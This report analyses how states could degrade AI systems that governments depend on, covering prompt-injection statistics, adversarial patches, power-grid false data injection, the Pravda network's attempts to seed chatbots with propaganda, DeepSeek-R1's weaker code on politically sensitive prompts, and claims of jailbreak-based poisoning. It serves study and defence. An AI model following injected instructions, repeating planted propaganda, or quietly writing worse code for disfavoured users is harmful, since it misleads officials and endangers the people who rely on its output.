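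The attacker's skill matters as much. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and set it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the contest. It found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, while human contestants succeeded in only a small share. In the contest itself, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attacks Gray Swan classed as very strong succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time, and that the rate rose to 63% when the attacker had 100 attempts. A model's low failure rate against earlier attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a state with its own research team.

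Averages also hide weak spots. Anthropic let an automated attacker make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks, and 0.56% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, the attacker would have broken about 27 of the 40 tasks at least once:

40 × (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰) ≈ 27

The attack succeeded on 13 of the 40 tasks and failed on the other 27 in all 200 attempts. An agency therefore learns less from the average success rate than from whether its own work resembles the 13 tasks where the attack succeeded.

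Safeguards outside the model reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 3.7% of attempts to zero on 129 web-browsing tasks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A perfect score on 129 tasks with ten attempts each is also compatible with a small failure rate, and an agency's own tool might not include Anthropic's safeguards.

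Most of these tests measure theft, destruction or unauthorised payments. *INFUSE* (2026) is more useful for assessing reliability because it also checked whether the agents still did their assigned work. Injections compromised 19.6% of the attacked runs on average. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini's task success rate fell from 77.5% to 62.6%, and that of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell from 72.5% to 60.2%. Both models are old, but agencies often keep old models for years. Falls of this size are well outside normal error, so an agency that tracks task success should notice them.

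To deliver an injection, an attacker only needs a way to add text to something the system reads. One hidden instruction affects every task in which an agent reads it, and can keep doing so until somebody removes the document. Its consequences can last longer, for example if a coding agent has changed a program. The result can look like a normal error if the attacker asks the agent to omit an email, but not if the attacker asks it to cancel an order.

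### Markings and decoys

An intelligence agency's ship-counting program analyzes images, and an attacker can alter what the camera captures. Researchers do this with patches, printed patterns that they adjust by computer until the recognition software stops detecting the object.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested adversarial patches against a program that finds cars in aerial photographs. They tried a poster about 1.2 metres long on a car's roof and strips laid on the ground around the car. In simulation, the strips cut the program's confidence that a car was present by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof poster.

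They then printed both and photographed real cars from a height of about 40 metres, and this time the roof poster worked better than the strips. In the street test, the poster reduced the program's confidence to between 20% and 34% of normal. With the strips, confidence was 43% of normal for one car and 75% for another. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewing angle spoil a pattern on the ground, while a poster on the roof moves with the car. The poster's effect varied more in a second test, filmed from a drone at about 60 metres, where confidence ranged from 21% to 75% of normal.

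In simulation, the program's accuracy score fell from 56% on clean images to 6% with the best roof poster that used an adjusted pattern. A random pattern of the same size lowered it to 20%, nearly three quarters of that drop. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the adjusted patterns. Their confidence figures support this better than the accuracy scores do, since the random poster cut confidence by only 29%. Still, an army might get much of the benefit from ordinary camouflage, such as a cheap tarpaulin.

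The experiment also favored the attacker, because Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the program, an older design called YOLOv3, and adjusted their patterns directly against it. An army that doesn't know what software its rival uses would have to test its patterns on a substitute and hope that they also work on the real system.

Attacks that work in research tests often fail on commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks that make road signs invisible to software. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when the attacker didn't know the target software. On the commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle had no effect, a success rate of under 7%. The other two worked every time, so the danger was real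 but limited to particular products.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is memory. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign therefore has to fool the camera at every look. An attacker who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the camera gets 20 independent looks:

- A sticker that hides the sign in 90% of looks hides it in all 20 with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.
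- A fake sign that fools only 10% of looks fools at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Consecutive frames are similar, so real looks aren't independent and the true gap would be smaller. But when Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks with published success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the software. If a military system remembers targets in the same way, it will resist concealment fairly well but decoys rather badly.

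In the war in Ukraine, both armies have put out dummy weapons and jammed or faked satellite-navigation signals. This shows that states at war will spend money to deceive enemy sensors, but it is poor field evidence about image recognition. When a missile destroys a wooden dummy launcher, the wreckage doesn't show whether software or a person picked the target. A faked navigation signal misleads a drone about its own position, which is a different failure from misreading an image.

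Making a whole system unreliable is also much harder than fooling a sensor once. A patch protects only the vehicle that carries it, and the software still counts the others as accurately as before. To spoil a rival's count of a brigade, an army would have to cover most of the brigade's vehicles with patterns that work from every direction and in every light. It might have to print new patterns each time the rival updated its software, and a radar image would probably show the vehicles anyway. Decoys scale better because each one adds a false target that somebody has to check, and analysts who keep finding dummies may start to doubt real targets.

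These attacks don't require access to the rival's computers, although knowing the software helps a great deal. The effect lasts only while the object is in view. One missed vehicle is well within the normal error of a program that scores 56% on clean images, so it may not raise suspicion, but a person who looks at the photograph will see a large, strange poster on the vehicle's roof.

### False measurements in the power grid

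Electricity operators can't measure every point in a network, so software estimates the state of the whole network from the available readings. Conventional software checks for bad data by comparing readings with one another. If 100 megawatts flow into a substation, the lines leaving it should carry about 100 megawatts in total, so one faulty meter will make the totals disagree. An attacker who controls enough meters can change several readings together so that the totals still agree.

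*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) notes that false data injection attacks can pass the conventional check. Machine-learning detectors catch many of them, but an attacker can adjust the false readings further to fool those detectors too. In the simulations of *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026), false readings evaded machine-learning detectors 84% of the time on average and distorted the estimated pattern of demand by 22%.

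Defenders can make these attacks harder. Chen and colleagues replaced the single detector with a changing group of detectors, which identified the disguised attacks with up to 94.2% accuracy. Accuracy passed 99% when the operator also varied physical settings of the grid, which would leave the attacker with outdated information about the network. These results come from computer simulations of standard test networks. A real control room has to deal with faulty meters, maintenance work and missing data, which could make an attack easier to hide or harder to plan.

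An attacker can also target forecasts, which may require less access. After a blackout, an operator reconnects customers in stages and has to predict how much power each group will draw. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines an attacker who alters public inputs to the forecasting model, such as weather data, and who can query the model but knows nothing else about it. If the forecast is too low, the operator may reconnect more customers than the supply can carry. The attack would work only during restoration, but a state that had caused the blackout would know when that was. Demand after a blackout is hard to predict even without an attack, so staff might well accept the error as normal.

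Routine forecasts are a less promising target. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) considers an attacker who raises a random share of the past demand figures an operator uses to build a simple statistical forecast, which is a form of training-data poisoning. If the attacker raises a share k of the figures by a proportion p, the forecasts will be too high by about k × p on average. Raising a tenth of the figures by 30% would make the forecasts about 3% too high.

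An operator might at first attribute a 3% error to a mediocre model. But it can compare its demand forecasts with actual demand every day, and errors that always go in the same direction will stand out within weeks unless the attacker also falsifies the new meter readings. In the meantime, the operator pays for power it doesn't need. An intelligence agency that has misjudged a rival's submarine fleet has no such daily check on its estimate.

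The protective relays that serve as a power grid's last safeguard don't depend on AI. Each relay disconnects a line when its own local measurement shows too much current, regardless of the control room software's output. To disable that protection, an attacker would have to corrupt the relay too. False data fed to an estimate or a forecast is therefore more likely to cause bad decisions, such as cutting off customers unnecessarily or keeping too little power in reserve, than to destroy equipment directly. Enough bad decisions could still cause a blackout on a day when the grid is already short of power.

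All of these experiments concern electricity, and the results don't transfer directly to water. A reservoir or tank usually takes hours to fill or drain, so staff have more time to notice a false reading, and they can often check a level or test a sample by hand.

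## Measurements of chatbots and foreign models already in use

Researchers who study public chatbots usually don't know what false material was introduced or where it went, as they would in a poisoning experiment. They ask questions and try to infer a cause from the answers. However, they study products people use rather than small models built for a test. Two groups of these measurements are relevant to state attacks. One concerns Russian propaganda websites whose owners may be writing for AI systems, and the other concerns Chinese models that anyone can download.

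### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified it in February 2024 and has traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 the network had 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard found that the network does no original reporting and copies from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*, from the Portuguese technology site Pplware,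 gives NewsGuard's newer figures of 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025.

The network's output hasn't grown everywhere. The Czech news site Volny reports in *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* that the German broadcaster NDR found that the network's German site had published over 800,000 articles in three years, an average of more than 700 a day. In June 2026 the site published about 100 a day.

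Few people read these articles. NewsGuard reports that one of the main English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The sites are also awkward to use. Researchers quoted in the Ukrainian outlet Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше* took this as a sign that the owners were writing for AI systems instead of people. The American Sunlight Project called this practice "LLM grooming" (an LLM is a large language model). Its researchers were cautious about motive, writing of the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

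The most direct evidence of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia and became a propagandist. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he publicly told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan doesn't own the network, but according to Volny, EK Stratcom Centre, a group of Russian exiles that advises Western governments, thinks he probably has some part in the network's influence on AI.

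The network started in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which suggests that AI was not its original purpose. Viginum found that the owners use standard tricks to raise their pages in search results, which also helps the pages reach chatbots that search the web. The owners may have noticed this later and exploited it. They may also just want large numbers to show their funders, since Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Even if the owners are targeting AI, their articles are about Ukraine, NATO and Western politics, and nothing in them suggests that the owners are targeting government systems.

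### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found far less support for false claims in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim.

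Later results vary just as widely. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that almost a fifth of answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Pplware reports that NewsGuard repeated its test in January 2026 with five Pravda claims, and that chatbots repeated them half the time. *Дослідження* (2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, describes how the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda body under European Union sanctions. NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on a test in August 2026, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a much better result. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the worst.

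| Audit | What the researchers asked about | What they counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, each in three ways | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 yes-or-no questions | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Subjects of Russian propaganda | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | Almost 20% |
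| NewsGuard, January 2026, in Pplware | Five Pravda claims | Repeating the claim as true | 50% |
| Demos, July 2026, in InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned body | Supporting or strengthening the claim | About 17% |
| NPR, August 2026 | 30 questions on Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | Not debunking the claim | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | About 70% |

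Some of the spread comes from wording. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although he hadn't, and six of the ten chatbots gave a reason. Alyukov's team asked whether he had banned it, which makes "no" an easier answer. NewsGuard also wrote a third of its prompts in the persona of a propagandist, and its published total doesn't separate these from ordinary questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the company for this and for not releasing its full list of prompts.

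Both teams asked in the same words whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, but their results differed, possibly because of timing. Four of NewsGuard's ten chatbots accepted the story, and one of them cited a Pravda article of 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published. Alyukov's team asked in late April, after NewsGuard and others had debunked the story online. In November, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) published an informal retest in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both the effigy and the Truth Social claims and linked to fact-checkers.

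The results also depend heavily on what counts as a bad answer. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude answered that Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture, that every report came from Russian state media, and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as repeating the claim, though an intelligence analyst would probably call it a decent summary. If we count only answers that presented a claim as true, GDI's rate falls from 70% to about 20% for Claude and from 71% to about 34% for Mistral Large, a French model. Demos found that about 17% of answers supported the propaganda and another 31% used it without saying where it came from, so a stricter auditor could have counted nearly half as bad.

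The biggest factor is probably how much else has been written on the subject. Researchers call a topic that reliable sources barely cover a data void. When a chatbot searches for such a topic, the propaganda may be all there is to find. The figures from Alyukov's team show the effect clearly:

- Three questions on well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, gave 96 answers, and none cited a Pravda site.
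- Five questions taken from NewsGuard gave 160 answers, of which 14 cited one.
- Five questions on obscure details found only in Pravda stories gave 160 answers, of which 20 did.

GDI asked only about data voids, which explains much of its 70% figure. NPR's questions came from recent news and included Russia's shelling of a famous monastery, which Kremlin outlets blamed on Ukraine. Every chatbot NPR tested rejected that false premise. Riddle, a site on Russian affairs, argues that the NewsGuard and Harvard results are therefore compatible, which seems right.

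Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids as an alternative explanation to deliberate grooming. They point out that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk and shows no sign of choosing neglected subjects. That is a fair argument about motive, but both explanations can be true. Inventing an event creates a data void because nobody else has covered it. Mainstream reporters had written nothing about the fall of Volnoye, for example, so the only coverage came from Russian state media.

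Intelligence analysts ask about obscure villages and minor units more often than the public does, so GDI's questions may be closer to theirs than NPR's are. Analysts also have reports that the public can't see. Those reports may cover what public sources lack, but a tool that falls back on the open web wouldn't benefit from them.

Language has a similar effect. Nordic journalists asked Copilot about a false rumour that a Dane had died in an attack on a flying school in Ukraine, and France 24 repeated the test. Copilot rejected the rumour in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene, Pplware reports. Alyukov's team asked all its questions in English, so its 5% figure may understate the problem in smaller languages.

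An average can also hide large differences between products. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the Harvard study, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites. In a wider NewsGuard audit of false news claims in 2025, which Mezha describes, Inflection's Pi failed 57% of the time and Claude 10%. The samples are also smaller than they look. The 416 answers in the Harvard study came from only 13 questions, and a different 13 might have given another result. NewsGuard's second test used only five claims, so the rise from 34% to 50% isn't good evidence that chatbots got worse.

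Most of these audits also lack a comparison with what people would otherwise have used. NPR made one by running its questions through ordinary search engines. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the search results did, while the AI summaries above the results did so more often. An official who switches from a search engine to a good chatbot may therefore see less propaganda.

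### Fetched or learned?

A chatbot may repeat a false claim that it found on a web page it just fetched or learned in training. Claims learned in training are much harder to remove.

Most of the evidence suggests that chatbots pick up propaganda through retrieval rather than training. Developers take months to train and release a model, so a chatbot that cites a two-week-old article must have looked it up. The same reasoning applies to GDI's questions in August about a capture that Russia had announced on 19 July. In its wider audit, NewsGuard found that the rate of false answers had risen from 18% to 35% in a year, and its editor McKenzie Sadeghi attributed the rise to live web search. Chatbots that used to decline questions about the news now searched for an answer and sometimes found propaganda.

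NewsGuard's report on the Pravda network first describes an attack on "retrieved data" but then explains grooming as a way of saturating training data, which blurs the distinction between the two. Volny cites the 250-document experiment as proof that a few pages can get information into any model, but that experiment planted gibberish rather than claims about the world.

False claims are harder to trace when a chatbot doesn't cite sources. All ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated some false claims, including two that don't cite sources. Those two might have learned the claims in training or simply gone along with a leading question. A missing citation also doesn't prove that a chatbot didn't search, since GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without citing a source. In the Harvard study, Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as an ordinary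 user would, so their results can't separate training from search either.

GDI came closest to testing what causes the errors. It blocked 191 Russian-linked sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 pairs of answers. Those sites appeared in Claude's search results in 30 cases without the block and in only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of 34). Other sites may have carried the same claims, or Claude may have been responding to how GDI worded the question. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from blocking, but the results don't support the idea that these sites alone caused the errors.

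A rough calculation suggests that the network has little influence on training for well-covered subjects. If a developer collected all six million articles from 2025 and they averaged 500 tokens each, they would total three billion tokens, or 0.03% of a training set of 10 trillion. That is less than a third of the share that had little lasting effect on the larger models in the propaganda experiment. Removing duplicates, as developers do, would reduce the share further, because the network mostly publishes copies. However, the network might have published most of the existing text about an obscure village, and the overall share would then be a poor guide to its influence on that subject.

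Researchers could test whether propaganda has changed a model by turning off web search and putting the same questions to two versions, one trained before a false claim appeared and one trained after. If only the newer version repeated the claim, training would be the likely cause. Neither NewsGuard nor the Harvard study did this. For now, the audits are good evidence that propaganda reaches chatbots through search, but weak evidence that it has changed any model.

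### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive code

If a government uses a model built in a rival state, the rival wouldn't need to publish material and hope that it influences the model. The developer controls the training, and the rival government can put pressure on the developer. CrowdStrike, an American security company, produced the most striking measurement of such a model when it tested DeepSeek's open-weight R1.

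For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of who the code was for. The 121 descriptions included mentions of an industrial control system based in Tibet, American companies, a think tank and the Islamic State. The researchers sent each combination of task and description to each model five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model.

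With no extra description in the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt described the control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, also made the code significantly worse.

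Each description produced only 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. Chance could explain a gap of that size because CrowdStrike had so many descriptions to choose from. If the true rate was always 19% and each answer was independent, the worst of 120 descriptions would still reach 27.2% about one time in ten. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. The stronger evidence for the effect is that the bad results clustered around subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, which chance wouldn't explain. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed the same tendency, often more strongly.

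Another language model judged whether the code was secure. A CrowdStrike researcher checked 85 of its verdicts and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between descriptions, so they don't explain this one. A judge that was more likely to call the same code vulnerable when it mentioned Tibet could have created a difference, and 85 checks spread over so many descriptions wouldn't reveal that bias.

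In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, the reasoning that R1 prints before it answers contained a full plan for the program, but R1 then refused to write it. CrowdStrike ran the bare weights, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its own service, so the refusals must have come from the weights themselves.

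CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to treat certain groups as bad, because Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and that this training could have affected unrelated work. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of behaviour changes how a model behaves elsewhere. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to settle the cause.

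The subjects that made R1's code worse fit the innocent explanation. A saboteur who wanted to harm the United States would make the code worse for American customers. CrowdStrike's descriptions included "a government organization" and "based in the USA", but the company doesn't single out either as making the code worse. Chinese intelligence might well want Tibetan and Uyghur websites to be easy to hack, but the extra flaws would have been little help, because about a fifth of the code was vulnerable even without these subjects in the prompt, and a hacker couldn't predict which programs would have the extra flaws.

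Still, to a user this looks very much like targeted degradation. Lawfare, an American national-security publication, notes that when the prompt contained no such phrases, R1's code was about as secure as code from Western open models. An agency that ran an ordinary coding test would have accepted the model. The study also can't rule out a deliberate backdoor, because the trigger might be a phrase nobody tried.

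### Official American evaluations

The US government has tested Chinese models too. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. It also gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions.

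TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese government talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The fourfold gap therefore matches the Chinese answers, while the gap in English was closer to double.

The result on malicious instructions is more worrying for an agency that wants to run AI agents, and CAISI has since repeated the point. But it measures vulnerability to prompt injection, which anybody can exploit, so a Chinese ministry using the model would be just as exposed to American hackers. Weak safety training is enough to explain this, and a government that wanted a secret way in would be unlikely to choose one that was open to everyone.

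CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of political questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the official talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had changed the questions, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. Kimi's results look like censorship aimed at Chinese citizens, which should be strongest in Chinese, rather than a campaign to mislead foreign officials, which would need to work in their languages.

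A small independent test found a different pattern for Russian. Volny reports that in 2025 the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi asked several chatbots seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian but used the Kremlin's vocabulary in two of the seven Russian answers. It may have picked up the terms from Russian text in its training data; Chinese censorship doesn't obviously explain them. Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in six of seven Russian answers and refused to answer six of the seven questions in English. When asked about the Bucha massacre, Alice generated a true answer, but the system replaced it with a refusal before users could see it. This is strong evidence that the output is controlled, though again the main audience appears to be in Russia.

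CAISI isn't a neutral party. Its report described Chinese models as "adversary AI", and President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for tests of their alignment with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. When NIST announced the results, the commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates". This lack of neutrality affects what CAISI chose to measure, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong, and other researchers can download the same weights to check them. A third country choosing between American and Chinese models would want to know whether the American models favour American talking points, which a test of agreement with Chinese talking points can't show.

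In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that China's best models were about eight months behind America's. A free model that close to the best is attractive to a ministry or contractor on a tight budget, but whoever adopts it also gets any bias in its weights.

### From outputs to motives and decisions

A pattern in a model's answers can have several causes, and collecting more answers won't always reveal which is responsible. With ten times as many answers, CrowdStrike could have estimated the effect of the word "Tibet" much more precisely without learning why it occurred. Finding the cause would require DeepSeek's training records or testimony from someone who worked there. In the Pravda case, the evidence about motive comes from Viginum's tracing of a company and from Dougan's speech, with very little from the chatbots' answers.

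The effect on governments is even harder to see, because these researchers tested public products and bare models, not an agency's own tool. Web traffic provides some evidence of real use. 24 Канал's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, a Ukrainian report on data for the last quarter of 2025, describes at least 300,000 visits from AI chatbots to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin Russian sites. Claude supplied almost 10% of the referrals to News Pravda, one of the network's sites. The data show that people follow these links outside an auditor's test, but not whether any of them were officials. Someone who clicks on a source may also be checking a claim they already doubt.

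An agency could learn far more from its own records than outsiders can from a public chatbot. If its tool logs the pages used for each answer, staff can count how many answers drew on a Pravda site and trace which of those reached a briefing. They could also rerun the questions without the suspect pages to see whether the answers change. Even if the answers clearly changed, staff would still need to establish whether the official who read the briefing would have decided differently.

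## Incident reports and official accusations

None of the best-known incidents or accusations is a confirmed case of a state degrading an AI system that another government relied on. The closest confirmed events are one involving an intern, one involving thieves, and one in which a chatbot made a mistake.

In the table below, "confirmed" means that the victim has acknowledged the event or independent evidence establishes it. "Alleged" means that someone has made a specific accusation that outsiders can't fully check. "Unsupported" means that the claim isn't backed by evidence about any particular event.

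| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intern sabotaged model training at ByteDance in 2024 | Confirmed by the company | He had no known link to a state |
| "Pliny the Liberator" poisoned DeepSeek R1 | Alleged | The only evidence is how the model behaved |
| Attackers doctored a popular AI software package in 2026 | Confirmed | They used it to steal passwords and keys |
| Chinese companies copied American models on a large scale | Alleged | Several American companies and three US agencies report it; China rejects the charge |
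| China has sabotaged American AI | Unsupported | The evidence concerns theft, or what China might do later |
| Foreign powers have poisoned Chinese AI | Unsupported | The Chinese ministry that warned about it named no incident |
| An enemy caused a false US report about a Chinese ship | Unsupported | Anonymous officials blame a chatbot's mistake |

### An insider at ByteDance and a doctored package

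ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said that its commercial models were unaffected and that online claims about the scale of the damage were greatly exaggerated. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

If ByteDance's account is right, a junior employee with ordinary access can spoil a training run. A spy in the same job could do the same and would take more care to disguise the damage as a bug. ByteDance could also find the culprit more easily than the victim of a poisoned web page could, because a company can check which of its staff touched a training job. Even so, it made its statement about two months after the dismissal, when rumours were already spreading online.

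An outsider can get similar access through the supply chain. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two doctored releases of LiteLLM, a free package that developers use to connect their software to language models. The added code searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM often handles every question sent to a model and every answer it returns, so the attackers could also have changed figures in answers, though stolen credentials are easier to turn into money.

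These attackers' choice to steal is some evidence of their motives, but their victims are still at risk of tampering. Someone who buys a stolen key to an agency's archive could plant documents there months after the theft, and investigators might never connect the two events.

### Did a lone researcher poison DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne's example of an integrity attack outside the laboratory is the work of "Pliny the Liberator", a pseudonymous researcher who publishes jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules. Pliny co-wrote the first-hand account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), for 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. According to the article, Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models ended up in R1's training data, and a prompt referring to Pliny's work then made R1 drop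 its safeguards.

Their evidence is R1's behaviour. They don't report finding the collection in the training data or comparing R1 with a model trained without it. As confirmation, they list a post in which Figueroa himself called the case data poisoning. They also mention that in July 2024 Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI, suggested that poisoned data would take about six months to affect new models. R1's release the following January fits that timing, but any jailbreak discovered that month would fit it too.

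Figueroa and Pliny say the prompt worked without a live internet connection. If so, R1 must have got Pliny's instructions from training, because it couldn't have fetched them while answering. Pliny made a different claim about another Chinese model at around the same time. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, he said he had jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max through its search tool, which picked up instructions he had put on the web months before. That is a prompt injection through retrieval, and it would work even if Alibaba had never trained on anything he wrote.

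Ruling out retrieval doesn't prove poisoning, because the prompt may have worked on its own. It openly encouraged R1 to break its rules, and R1's safeguards were weak. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes three general jailbreaking techniques that often bypassed the safeguards of DeepSeek's models and required little or no expertise. R1 may also have learned who Pliny was from news stories and social media, and then played the part the prompt suggested.

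R1's weights are public, so anyone could test these explanations by running the model on a computer with no network connection and sending it the prompt many times, sometimes with Pliny's name and sometimes with an invented one. If the invented name worked just as well, R1's training on Pliny's writing would be irrelevant. If only the real name worked, R1 must have learned something about him in training, though the test wouldn't show which pages it learned from.

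Later writers have made the story sound more certain. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1. Mahmood (2026) cites them in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. Mahmood also says that Pliny guessed which public text AI companies were collecting and changed it. Neither retelling adds technical evidence to the original article.

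Even if Pliny did poison R1, the effect was that it refused fewer requests. Nobody showed that it became less accurate, and accuracy would matter most to an agency using it to summarise reports.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulating in the US military had claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials checked the report more closely. They found that its contents came from an AI chatbot,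 which had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays CNN's account of how the mistake happened. A special operations analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and produced the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

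That second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a long Romanian version of CNN's story, describes the standard report as the kind of document military officials trust. The guess about the cargo would have raised questions if readers had been able to tell that it came from a chatbot.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN didn't say where the ship was heading. Homeland Security News Wire's claim that the components were supposedly going to Iran therefore needs another source. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, though a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial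 ones.

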